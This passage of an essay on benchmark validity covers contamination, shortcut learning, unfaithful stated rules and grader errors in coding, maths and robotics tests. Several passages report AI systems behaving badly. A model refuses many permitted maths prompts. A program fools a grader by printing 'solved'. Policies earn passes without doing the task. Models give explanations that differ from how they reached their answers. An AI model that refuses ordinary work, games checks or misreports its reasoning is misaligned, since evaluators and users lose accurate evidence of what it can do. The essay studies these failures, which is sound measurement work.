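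OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to pass problems they had seen in training. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them, and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The tests in SWE-bench Pro were also found to have defects.

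OpenAI published examples of recall but did not report how often it occurs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their experts revealed each problem description to a model piece by piece and checked its responses for details they had not yet revealed. Every model they tested recalled some details on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%.

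Other developers have kept the benchmark and filtered it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an auditing model that compares each repair with the original and estimates the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent repair would have. Removing the suspicious problems, about 8 to 15% of the total, narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain the lead, but the filter would miss a model that remembers only where the fault is and writes its own repair. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' code with the original changes and found no word-for-word copying, but this check would miss the same thing. *Cross-Context Verification* suggests running a model in several separate sessions, assuming that remembered solutions will recur and reasoned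 ones will vary. That can't work well for a one-line repair, which has few correct forms.

### New items and altered items

A tester can also set questions whose answers the model can't have memorised. The easiest way is to use questions from after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training data end, and compare the score with that on older questions. But the two sets may differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 problems that appeared after its release, and some of that gap may reflect difficulty rather than memory. A new question may also resemble many old ones, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication doesn't guarantee a clean test.

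Comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release is even harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* and found that 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. In a larger collection, the old models were also the weak ones, and the estimated effect of exposure on one mathematics test was positive or negative depending on how the items were weighted.

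Writing new items to the same specification avoids some of these problems. In 2024 researchers did this for GSM8K, a test made up of school arithmetic word problems. Some models did worse on the new set, GSM1k, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old one. However, the new items have to match the old ones in difficulty, and they stay fresh only until someone publishes them.

Altering existing test items takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one template, in which a cook peels some number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches, and the question is how long a given total will take. A program fills in the name, the food and the numbers. Models of that time often did worse on the altered problems, and adding a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to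 65%.

More recent models do much better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reused the same 100 problems and found that the stronger of four models coped well with rewording, typing errors and layout changes. All four still did badly when the question included contradictory instructions or an impossible premise. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, rewrote 130 high-school mathematics problems with new stories and variable names but the same numbers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of about one problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly. Two Claude models lost 3.3 points, and the worst of the small models lost 11.5.

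But these rewritten problems keep their original answers, so a model that recognised a problem under its new story could still recall the answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It disguises competition problems, for example by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and tells the models how to decode them. A model that does so recovers the original problem and may remember the solution. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, while some open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost more than half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which reveals little about its mathematical ability.

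Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from relying on a remembered answer. Kirtane and colleagues also ran 21 small and medium-sized open models on GSM-Symbolic, and the larger models' scores fell only slightly. Qwen3-14B, for instance, scored 96.3% on the GSM8K test and 93.9% on the altered problems. Leading models have since passed a harder test of this kind by proving the open conjectures described earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have been remembered from training, because no one had proved it before.

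When a model's score drops after the numbers in a problem are changed, the new sums may simply be harder, so the drop isn't always a sign of memorized answers. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the versions hardest for a given model, and got drops up to five times as large as with random versions. They tested older open models, whose errors on moderately hard versions were typically slips in arithmetic, which a program that really adds can also make.

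### How much of the score is memory

Chen and colleagues adapted the method to software. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing how the programs behaved, mainly by renaming files, functions and classes consistently, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the problem descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested only on the 300 problems with the most evidence of leakage, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. Renaming accounted for most of the drop, while rewording the descriptions alone made almost no difference.

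Odd names might also make code harder to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer problems in the same way, and GPT-5.4-mini's score did not change. That supports the memory explanation, but the model solved only 19 of these problems (17.3%). If its passes had fallen by the same proportion as on the old problems, it would have solved four or five fewer, so a smaller effect of odd names could easily have gone unnoticed.

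Xiao and Cheng found much less inflation. They compared the scores of 47 public models, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, on four benchmarks and on paraphrases of the same items. A model that has memorised an item should do better on the original than on the paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also make items harder for all models, so they took each model's drop in score and subtracted the drop for a Llama 2 model that they treated as uncontaminated.

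This study is especially useful because it first tested the measure on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Leaking the test raised the measure by 18.7 percentage points on average, while training on legitimate practice material left it near zero. The measure did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written items did.

The typical excess among the public models was zero, and 95% of cases were at or below 3.5 points. The largest excess was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. The models ranked in almost the same order on the paraphrased items as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

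The two studies are compatible. Xiao and Cheng's measure can't detect any inflation that the Llama 2 model shares, so it mostly shows that contamination gave few models an advantage over the others. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone judging whether the best one can do a job. Xiao and Cheng also tested models that are now a few generations old. A paraphrase test would have detected almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because the models relied on familiar names in the code rather than the wording of the question.

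### When remembering is the ability

Some tests are meant to measure the ability to remember facts. Nobody can work out by reasoning that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so a model that recalls this from an encyclopaedia answers a geography question in the intended way. If the model has memorised only that the answer to question 12 is C, it isn't answering as intended and will fail when the tester shuffles the options.

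Contamination can spoil a test of facts even if the model really learns each fact. A test of 100 capitals and rivers is usually a sample for estimating how much geography the model knows. If the model has studied those 100 facts in particular, its score is weak evidence of how well it knows the thousands of others.

A model that answers a reasoning question by recalling the answer has not shown the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Many benchmarks test a mix of recall and reasoning. Wang and colleagues left out the shorter half of the questions in two of their medical benchmarks because short questions are more likely to need only a remembered fact. A question with a long case history requires the model to combine several facts about a patient, unless it remembers the answer.

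Remembering a method is different from remembering an answer. A student who uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the length of a ladder still has to see that the theorem applies and use it with new numbers, and school examiners accept this even though the student didn't rediscover the theorem. A model's pass by the same means counts if the test is meant to measure whether it can solve such problems, but not if the test is meant to measure whether it can invent methods.

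Familiarity with a subject is harder to classify. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent took 37 steps to fix a Django bug and 217 steps to reach the same fix when the code was disguised. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also knows where to look, and people call that expertise. The score on the original code may be the relevant one for a company that uses Django, but a company with private code should expect a score closer to the one on disguised code.

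Then there are skills that a model acquires by training on tasks like those in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half, and then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR consists of reasoning problems based on stories, and they paired it with a set of detective puzzles. They paired MBPP with HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

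| Benchmark and extra training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworded versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

With exact copies of MBPP problems, Olmo behaved rather like the memoriser, improving a lot on the problems it had seen and hardly at all on the others. It learned something more general from the reworded versions, which even helped on HumanEval. With MuSR, it learned to solve problems from that benchmark, including ones it hadn't trained on, but got no better at the detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The puzzles are weak evidence, though, because Olmo scored barely above chance on them throughout, and they may have been too hard for any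 improvement to show.

Even light training on the test can produce the effect. When the researchers mixed reworded problems from one half of MuSR into ordinary training data, with four versions of each problem per 10,000 examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without those problems. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the model trained without them got worse.

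### How far the success extends

One way to distinguish ability from remembered answers is to test how far a model's success extends to items it hasn't seen. A tester can start with the original item, then reword it, change its numbers, write new items to the same specification, and finally use other tests of the same ability. The score supports a claim about ability only for the range of items on which the model keeps succeeding. The Olmo model trained on MuSR can solve MuSR problems, an ability that goes beyond remembering answers but is narrower than reasoning about stories in general. The one trained on exact copies of MBPP has gained little beyond the answers to particular exercises.

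This makes the distinction between recall and ability a matter of degree, and it allows remembered methods and trained skills to count as abilities. As with the program that had memorised every two-digit sum, whether a success shows the ability depends on how wide a range of cases the claim covers.

Success on unseen items doesn't prove that a particular earlier pass came from the ability. GPT-5.2 can presumably repair many faults it has never seen, but it may still have remembered the repair to the login function. For most purposes this hardly matters, because people who use a model care about what it can do next. Failure on unseen items is also ambiguous unless the tester has checked that they are no harder than the old ones, for example by giving both sets to people.

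Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own project. Developers could try to train models on every common task. Users would then seldom ask for anything unfamiliar, and shallow generalisation might be good enough. That could well be right for routine work. But a company that wants a model to find faults in an unusual program, or a laboratory that wants help with a new kind of experiment, would learn little from scores on tasks the model had practised.

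## Right answers from the wrong cues

Testing a model on new questions reveals whether it memorised the old ones, but not whether it relies on a cue that the new questions also contain. A model that copies the number at the top of each prompt would get full marks on any number of new sums, as long as each sum was numbered with its answer. Researchers call this kind of method a shortcut, because it leads to a high score without the ability the test was meant to measure.

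### How models learn shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on a set of examples. Any feature that predicts the right answer will help, even if it has little to do with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but because it had learned to use position rather than shape, it did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the answer.

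At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures don't show which rule their maker intended. The rule a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on which rule is easiest to learn. Once a simple rule predicts the answers, the usual training methods do little to push the network towards another.

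Real data contain cues like this too. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. In her 2024 post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell mentions a system for spotting skin cancer that used a ruler in the photograph as a cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so such a cue ends up in both, and the test can't reveal that the model depends on it.

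According to *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), shortcuts reduce a language model's errors during training but hinder reasoning that would carry over to other problems. The paper describes a method meant to identify the training examples responsible. The changes these examples make to the model tend to conflict with changes that would help on a separate set of problems, and these conflicting changes come mostly from the words of the answer. Giving such examples less weight made the models' reasoning more robust.

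### From a horse to language models

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is still the standard example of a shortcut. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 trials when large blinders blocked his view. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realising it when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans did just as well when the questioner only thought of a number and didn't ask the question.

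An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily this sort of test can go wrong. Hans kept trying to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he could see the questioner. He got 72% of those trials right, against 24% when he definitely could not see. His owner counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. This raised his score for those conditions to about 53% and made it look as if he did not need to see the questioner.

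McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used a similar approach in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to find a shortcut in language models that decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That assumption fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

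Of the training pairs the rule applied to, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right about 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, a word such as "not" appeared only in the first sentence, and a model could learn a separate rule for those. With both rules, a model could get up to 95% of the pairs right without understanding who did what to whom.

McCoy and colleagues then wrote test pairs on which the word-matching rule and two related ones would fail. Four models that had done well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the best of the four, scored 0% when the two people in a sentence swapped roles. Yet other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects in a different task, so it seems to have had the information it needed but not used it. Adding similar pairs to the training data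 reduced the problem.

The researchers could count the supporting and contradicting examples because each model had learned the task from one known dataset. Today's general models learn from a vast range of text, so a quirk of one dataset matters less, and they are often first given a particular task in the prompt. But a few worked examples in a prompt can also contain a misleading cue, and developers still train models on narrow data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discusses a study in which extra training on artificial problems about cause and effect greatly improved a model's accuracy. The study did not investigate whether the model was reasoning or using a shortcut.

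### Robots that cannot read their instructions

Robotics is one field where models still learn from narrow data. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited the five most widely reported benchmarks in which simulated robots handle objects. One of them, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone. Each task comes with a written instruction. People often take a high score to show that a policy (the program controlling the robot) is broadly skilled at handling objects.

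Jiang and colleagues call a policy a shortcut if it reaches the score without having the capability, and they call a benchmark "shortcut-solvable" if such a policy exists. To test for one, they built a deliberately simple policy, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known policy. The probe also cannot read. Each benchmark takes its instructions from a fixed public list, and the probe receives only an instruction's place on that list. For task 7, it looks up a set of numbers that were random before training, and it can learn to link them to what that task requires.

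The table compares the probe with a widely cited large policy and the best published result. The CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and the others are percentages of successful attempts.

| Benchmark | Probe | Widely cited large policy | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
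| LIBERO, Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |
| CALVIN, new scene | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4 | 72.8 | 96.1 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 49.6 | 79.2 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

The probe comes within a percentage point of the best result on three of the four parts of LIBERO. On CALVIN it does better than a widely used policy but much worse than the best one, and on the remaining benchmarks it is far behind. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the researchers scored several versions on the benchmark itself and reported the best, but this is very unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores on LIBERO.

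The probe still has to see the objects and move them, so a high LIBERO score remains good evidence that a policy can carry out those tasks in those scenes. It is much weaker evidence that the policy understands instructions, since the probe would have nothing to look up for a task that isn't on the list.

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that other high scorers use the same shortcut. They compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing doesn't show that someone can drive, though many who pass are good drivers. Their general principle, that a score is evidence of a capability only if every policy that reaches it has the capability, seems too strict. A positive medical test is evidence of a disease even though some healthy people test positive. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a capable policy is to reach the score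 than an incapable one.

To find out whether a policy uses a shortcut, a tester has to change what the policy might be relying on. Jiang and colleagues did this with a SimplerEnv task in which the robot puts a green block on a yellow one. In one test they reversed the instruction, and in another they placed the target block on top of another block instead of on the table. Both situations were about as common in the training data as the official one. Two lower-scoring policies did worst with the reversed instruction, which suggests that they made little use of it. Two higher-scoring policies handled the reversal but did much worse with the raised block. They may have used a different shortcut, treating every block as if it sat on the table, since the benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge.

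### Checking the rule behind the answer

A tester can also ask a language model what rule it followed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with 480 ConceptARC puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle tests a simple concept, such as inside and outside, by showing a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that a single correct answer doesn't show that the solver can generalise the concept, because another strategy may have worked for that puzzle.

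The models received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour, and had to give both the new grid and the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples but relied on an unintended pattern, or didn't fit them at all. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it could run code, slightly more than the 73% that human participants got right. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

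The comparison with people is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that went with people's correct grids. o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on about 55% of the puzzles. People did so on between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended ones. People also saw coloured pictures rather than digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts with digits.

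Some of the models' rules are odd. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest, which happened to produce the right grid. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.

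ConceptARC has three test grids for each set of examples, which helps to catch rules that succeed by luck. In one puzzle only two answers were plausible, and o3's rule would pick the right one about half the time. If its successes were independent, it would pass all three grids only about one time in eight. But extra test items from the same source may not expose a rule that relies on a cue they all share. Claude's rule for overlapping shapes works on all three test grids, even though it would fail on very similar puzzles where the bottom shape happened to be more solid.

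Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from the related ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. In two runs, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. The researchers suggest that training on such puzzles had made the model's success depend on the usual digits. Grids of symbols might also be harder for the model to read, so this preliminary experiment doesn't establish why the scores fell.

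A tester who looked only at the grids could also underestimate how often a model grasped the concept. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

All this assumes that the rule a model states is the rule it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the model's grid, and for puzzles in digits it did in 92% to 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the model used the rule when the rule is strange and leads to a particular wrong grid, since another method would be unlikely to produce that grid. It is weaker evidence when the grid is correct, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each,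 the stated rule fell into the same class every time for only a little over half of the puzzles, so an odd rule on one run doesn't mean that the model always solves the puzzle that way.

Philosophers ask whether a success can still come from ability when the explanation given for it is false. Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that such success is often luck. He had a language model tune a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. The model chose among 12 settings, predicted what each change would do and saw the resulting measurements. Its changes improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, it predicted that a change would reduce cache misses, when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3%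 faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%.

Chacón Sartori applies Sosa's distinction and concludes that the model's actions can be accurate without being apt (accurate because of skill). But a false explanation doesn't rule out competence. Rudy, for example, is a good driver even though he thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Chacón Sartori himself suggests that the model succeeded because its training had taught it rules of thumb that work. If so, many of its successes may have been apt, and the false explanations show only that it was bad at explaining them. Knowing how often a random choice among the 12 settings improves performance would help rule out luck.

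His second experiment supports assessing the two abilities separately. When the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network, 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its actions helped. In one case, it correctly attributed instability to a change of training method, but its fix made the results worse. To test whether a model can tune programs, an examiner should therefore score the tuning, and score the explanations only if people will rely on them.

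A model's written working may not be what produces its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained to solve problems of the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* by first writing down the result of the subtraction. The models relied less on this written step when the value of *c* strongly hinted at the answer, as when *c* is 0 and the answer must be 0. Skipping the subtraction in that case is valid, and most people would do it too. The answer is therefore not right by coincidence, even though the written working is misleading about how the model got it.

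### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see how it reached an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this work, discusses questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where Chopin was born, for example, a model could first identify Poland and then its capital, or it could go straight from "Chopin" to "Warsaw" because the words often occur together. Studies of models' internal states have found that models form the intermediate answer for some questions but bypass it when a question allows a shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by a factor of nearly three.

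The survey also reports that models doing arithmetic without written steps often ignore the order of the numbers even when it matters. Suppose a model correctly answers 15 to (9 − 4) × 3. If it ignores order, it will also answer 15 to (4 − 9) × 3, where the right answer is −15. A test that always puts the larger number first would not reveal this fault.

A researcher could investigate such a model as follows:

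1. Look for an internal state that represents 5, the result of the subtraction.
2. Run the model on (8 − 2) × 3, and copy the corresponding state, which should represent 6, into the first calculation.
3. See whether the answer changes from 15 to 18. If it does, the model was using the intermediate result. If it stays at 15, the answer came from somewhere else.
4. Compare the states for 9 − 4 and 4 − 9. If they are the same and the answer depends on nothing else, the model will get one of the two wrong.

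The third step matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer, as BERT's trouble with subjects and objects suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened in a similar way when they removed the number helix from GPT-J, which made the model worse at addition.

Asking the model for (4 − 9) × 3 would be much quicker than looking inside it. Behavioural tests usually take less work when someone has already thought of the cue, but looking inside may reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to test.

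### Shortcuts and unfamiliar abilities

A model can use a method unlike ours without taking a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine which matches human performance must use a human strategy, and describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They recommend adapting a rule from animal psychology, so that researchers don't credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results. This sensibly places the burden of proof on those who credit the model with the ability, but the shortcut has to explain all the results, including those on items where the suspected cue is missing.

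One reason to demand humanlike reasoning is that, as Beger and colleagues argue, models will need to grasp the abstractions people use if they are to generalise as people do and explain themselves in ways people understand. François Chollet designed ARC, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is based, to measure a humanlike form of intelligence. A claim that a model has *humanlike* abstract reasoning is a claim about its method, so a right answer based on the numbers that encode colours doesn't support it.

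However, the method may not matter if the success is robust. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a method that fails when conditions change, and say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that in medicine people may want machines to outperform human judgment, which could mean using features doctors ignore. Beger and colleagues also accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be welcome, for example in finding new patterns in protein data.

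The two views agree on many cases. Claude's rule about the bottom shape is both unlike ours and fragile, so both sides would reject it. They disagree about the helix method of addition, which is unlike ours but not fragile in this way. Denying that a model using this method adds would restrict "adding" to what people do in their heads, and what pocket calculators do wouldn't count as adding either.

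One of Gemini's ConceptARC rules is harder to classify. In a puzzle about inside and outside, the rule deleted a magenta cell if the cell touched black space that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a substitute for the concept of being inside something. But checking whether a region is cut off from the edge is a sound test of enclosure, whatever the enclosure's shape, and a programmer might well use it. The rule's weakness is that it considers one cell at a time and so can break up objects. Given a solid three-by-three magenta block in open space, it would delete the outer eight cells and leave the middle one. A tester can demonstrate this flaw with one new grid, and the objection to the rule should rest on it rather than on how people think about containment.

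Robust success therefore seems the better standard for most claims about ability, but humanlike reasons are useful evidence because testers can try only some of the cases that matter. If a person explains a puzzle in terms of objects and what lies inside them, testers can draw on long experience with other people to guess which new puzzles that person will solve. They have much less experience with an unfamiliar method, so they have to try more cases before trusting it.

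### Is a dependable cue a kind of luck?

When a model follows a cue that works throughout a test but fails outside it, its success is closer to that of Temp, who relied on a hidden helper without knowing it, than to that of the archer Archie. Archie had environmental luck, because he picked the only target without a force field, but he hit it by shooting well. The network that looked for hospital markers did not succeed by recognising pneumonia, and Hans did not succeed by doing arithmetic. Luck is not the main problem with Hans's performance, since he would have kept succeeding for as long as his questioners knew the answers and stayed in view.

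Environmental luck is a better description when the model uses the relevant ability but has it only under some conditions. CALVIN may be an example. During training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The policy X-VLA then completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer. New task sequences with the usual block positions changed the scores by at most 0.11, so the block positions caused the drops.

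X-VLA does see and move the blocks, and that skill presumably explains its successes in the official test, but it could easily have failed from other starting positions that its training had covered. In Sosa's terms, the successes may be apt but not secure. Calling this luck is a little generous to the developers, who can compare versions of a policy on the official test and keep the one that does best there. Such a policy is more like an archer hired for hitting one particular target than like Archie, who chose his target at random.

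## Passing the grader without doing the task

When the policy X-VLA passed a CALVIN task, the blocks had at least moved as instructed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on another robotics benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, where X-VLA was told to press a bell. It lowered its gripper, stopped in the air above the bell, and got a pass. The question of whether it succeeded through skill or luck doesn't arise, because it didn't press the bell.

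### Instructions and checks

A grader almost always applies a check that someone wrote to stand in for the instruction. For the bell, the check requires a point of contact with the gripper, but the simulator sometimes registers one when the two are up to 2 cm apart.

A grader can make two kinds of error when its check differs from the instruction. It can give credit for work the model didn't do, which is a false pass, or deny credit for work the model did, which is a false failure. The grader-fooler, which prints "solved" for every sum, gets all its marks from false passes. A grader that accepts only digits would give a false failure to a program that answered 47 + 38 with "eighty-five".

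Benchmark makers often test a grader on a solution they know is correct. RoboTwin, for example, keeps a starting arrangement only if a scripted expert passes when starting from it. This confirms that the grader accepts one correct solution, but not that it rejects unfinished work or accepts other correct solutions.

### How the errors bias a score

Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model really completes, *p* the share of uncompleted tasks that the grader passes, and *f* the share of completed tasks that it fails. Then

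score = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*p*.

Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad work and fails 5% of good work. Three models attempt 100 tasks each:

| Tasks really completed | Correct passes | False passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| 60 | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| 100 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The grader scores the weakest model too high and the strongest too low, so the gap between them is 68 marks when it should be 80. The middle model's score is almost right, but only because its 4 false passes nearly cancel its 3 false failures. A pass from a weak model is also weaker evidence that the model did the task. Only 19 of the weakest model's 27 passes are real, or about 70%, compared with 93% for the middle model.

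Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

*t* = (score − *p*) / (1 − *p* − *f*).

For the weakest model, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.20, the correct value. But the correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model, and with real graders they often aren't.

### An audit of robot benchmarks

Song and colleagues audited the graders for 142 tasks in three simulated robotics benchmarks, mostly by automated means. For each task, the audit goes as follows:

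1. A language model writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the grader's code accepts.
2. It proposes up to four situations in which the two would disagree, and predicts the grader's verdict on each.
3. It builds each situation in the simulator and runs the original grader.
4. If the verdict is as predicted, another model looks at pictures of the scene and judges whether the verdict is wrong. It sees the instruction but not the code, so the grader's logic can't influence it.

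A defect counts only if the pictures clearly show that the verdict is wrong, the unmodified grader produced that verdict, and the situation could really arise. A situation in which the program has placed an object in mid-air doesn't qualify. Several situations that expose the same flaw in the same task count as one defect.

The language model proposed 568 situations, and the grader gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After review, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, about a third of all the tasks. Forty were false passes and 21 were false failures. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. They also checked 50 rejected cases and found no real defects. The audit may well have missed some defects, since the model made at most four proposals per task.

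The benchmarks differ in the kinds of grading errors they make. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false passes. For example, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as being in the cup. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 are false failures. One grader rejects a figure 8 for being upside down, even though it looks the same either way. RoboTwin has 20 false passes and 11 false failures, and about half of these arise because its graders check the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one case, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above a stand, and the grader recorded the mouse as placed as soon as the gripper received the command to open.

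RoboTwin ends an attempt as soon as its success check passes, so the record doesn't show whether the robot would have finished the task or stopped there. When Song and colleagues let ten such attempts continue with the gripper opening, the object ended up in the right place each time.

They then repaired the graders. The new versions measure the physical state of the scene, test what the instruction asks for and nothing else, and require success to last for one second. The scripted experts still passed. The table shows how the repairs changed the scores of some published policies on the same attempts, in percentages:

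| Policy and benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa365 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Rex-M1, RoboDojo | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks. The other figures cover only tasks with a known defect, so the changes across those whole benchmarks would be smaller. VPP's gain is only about ten attempts.

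The ranking of the policies did not change, but results on single tasks changed far more. On the bell task, X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5 lost all of its successes, while LingBot-VA lost none. The false-pass rate therefore depends heavily on the policy, and no single correction would have given the right score for all three.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

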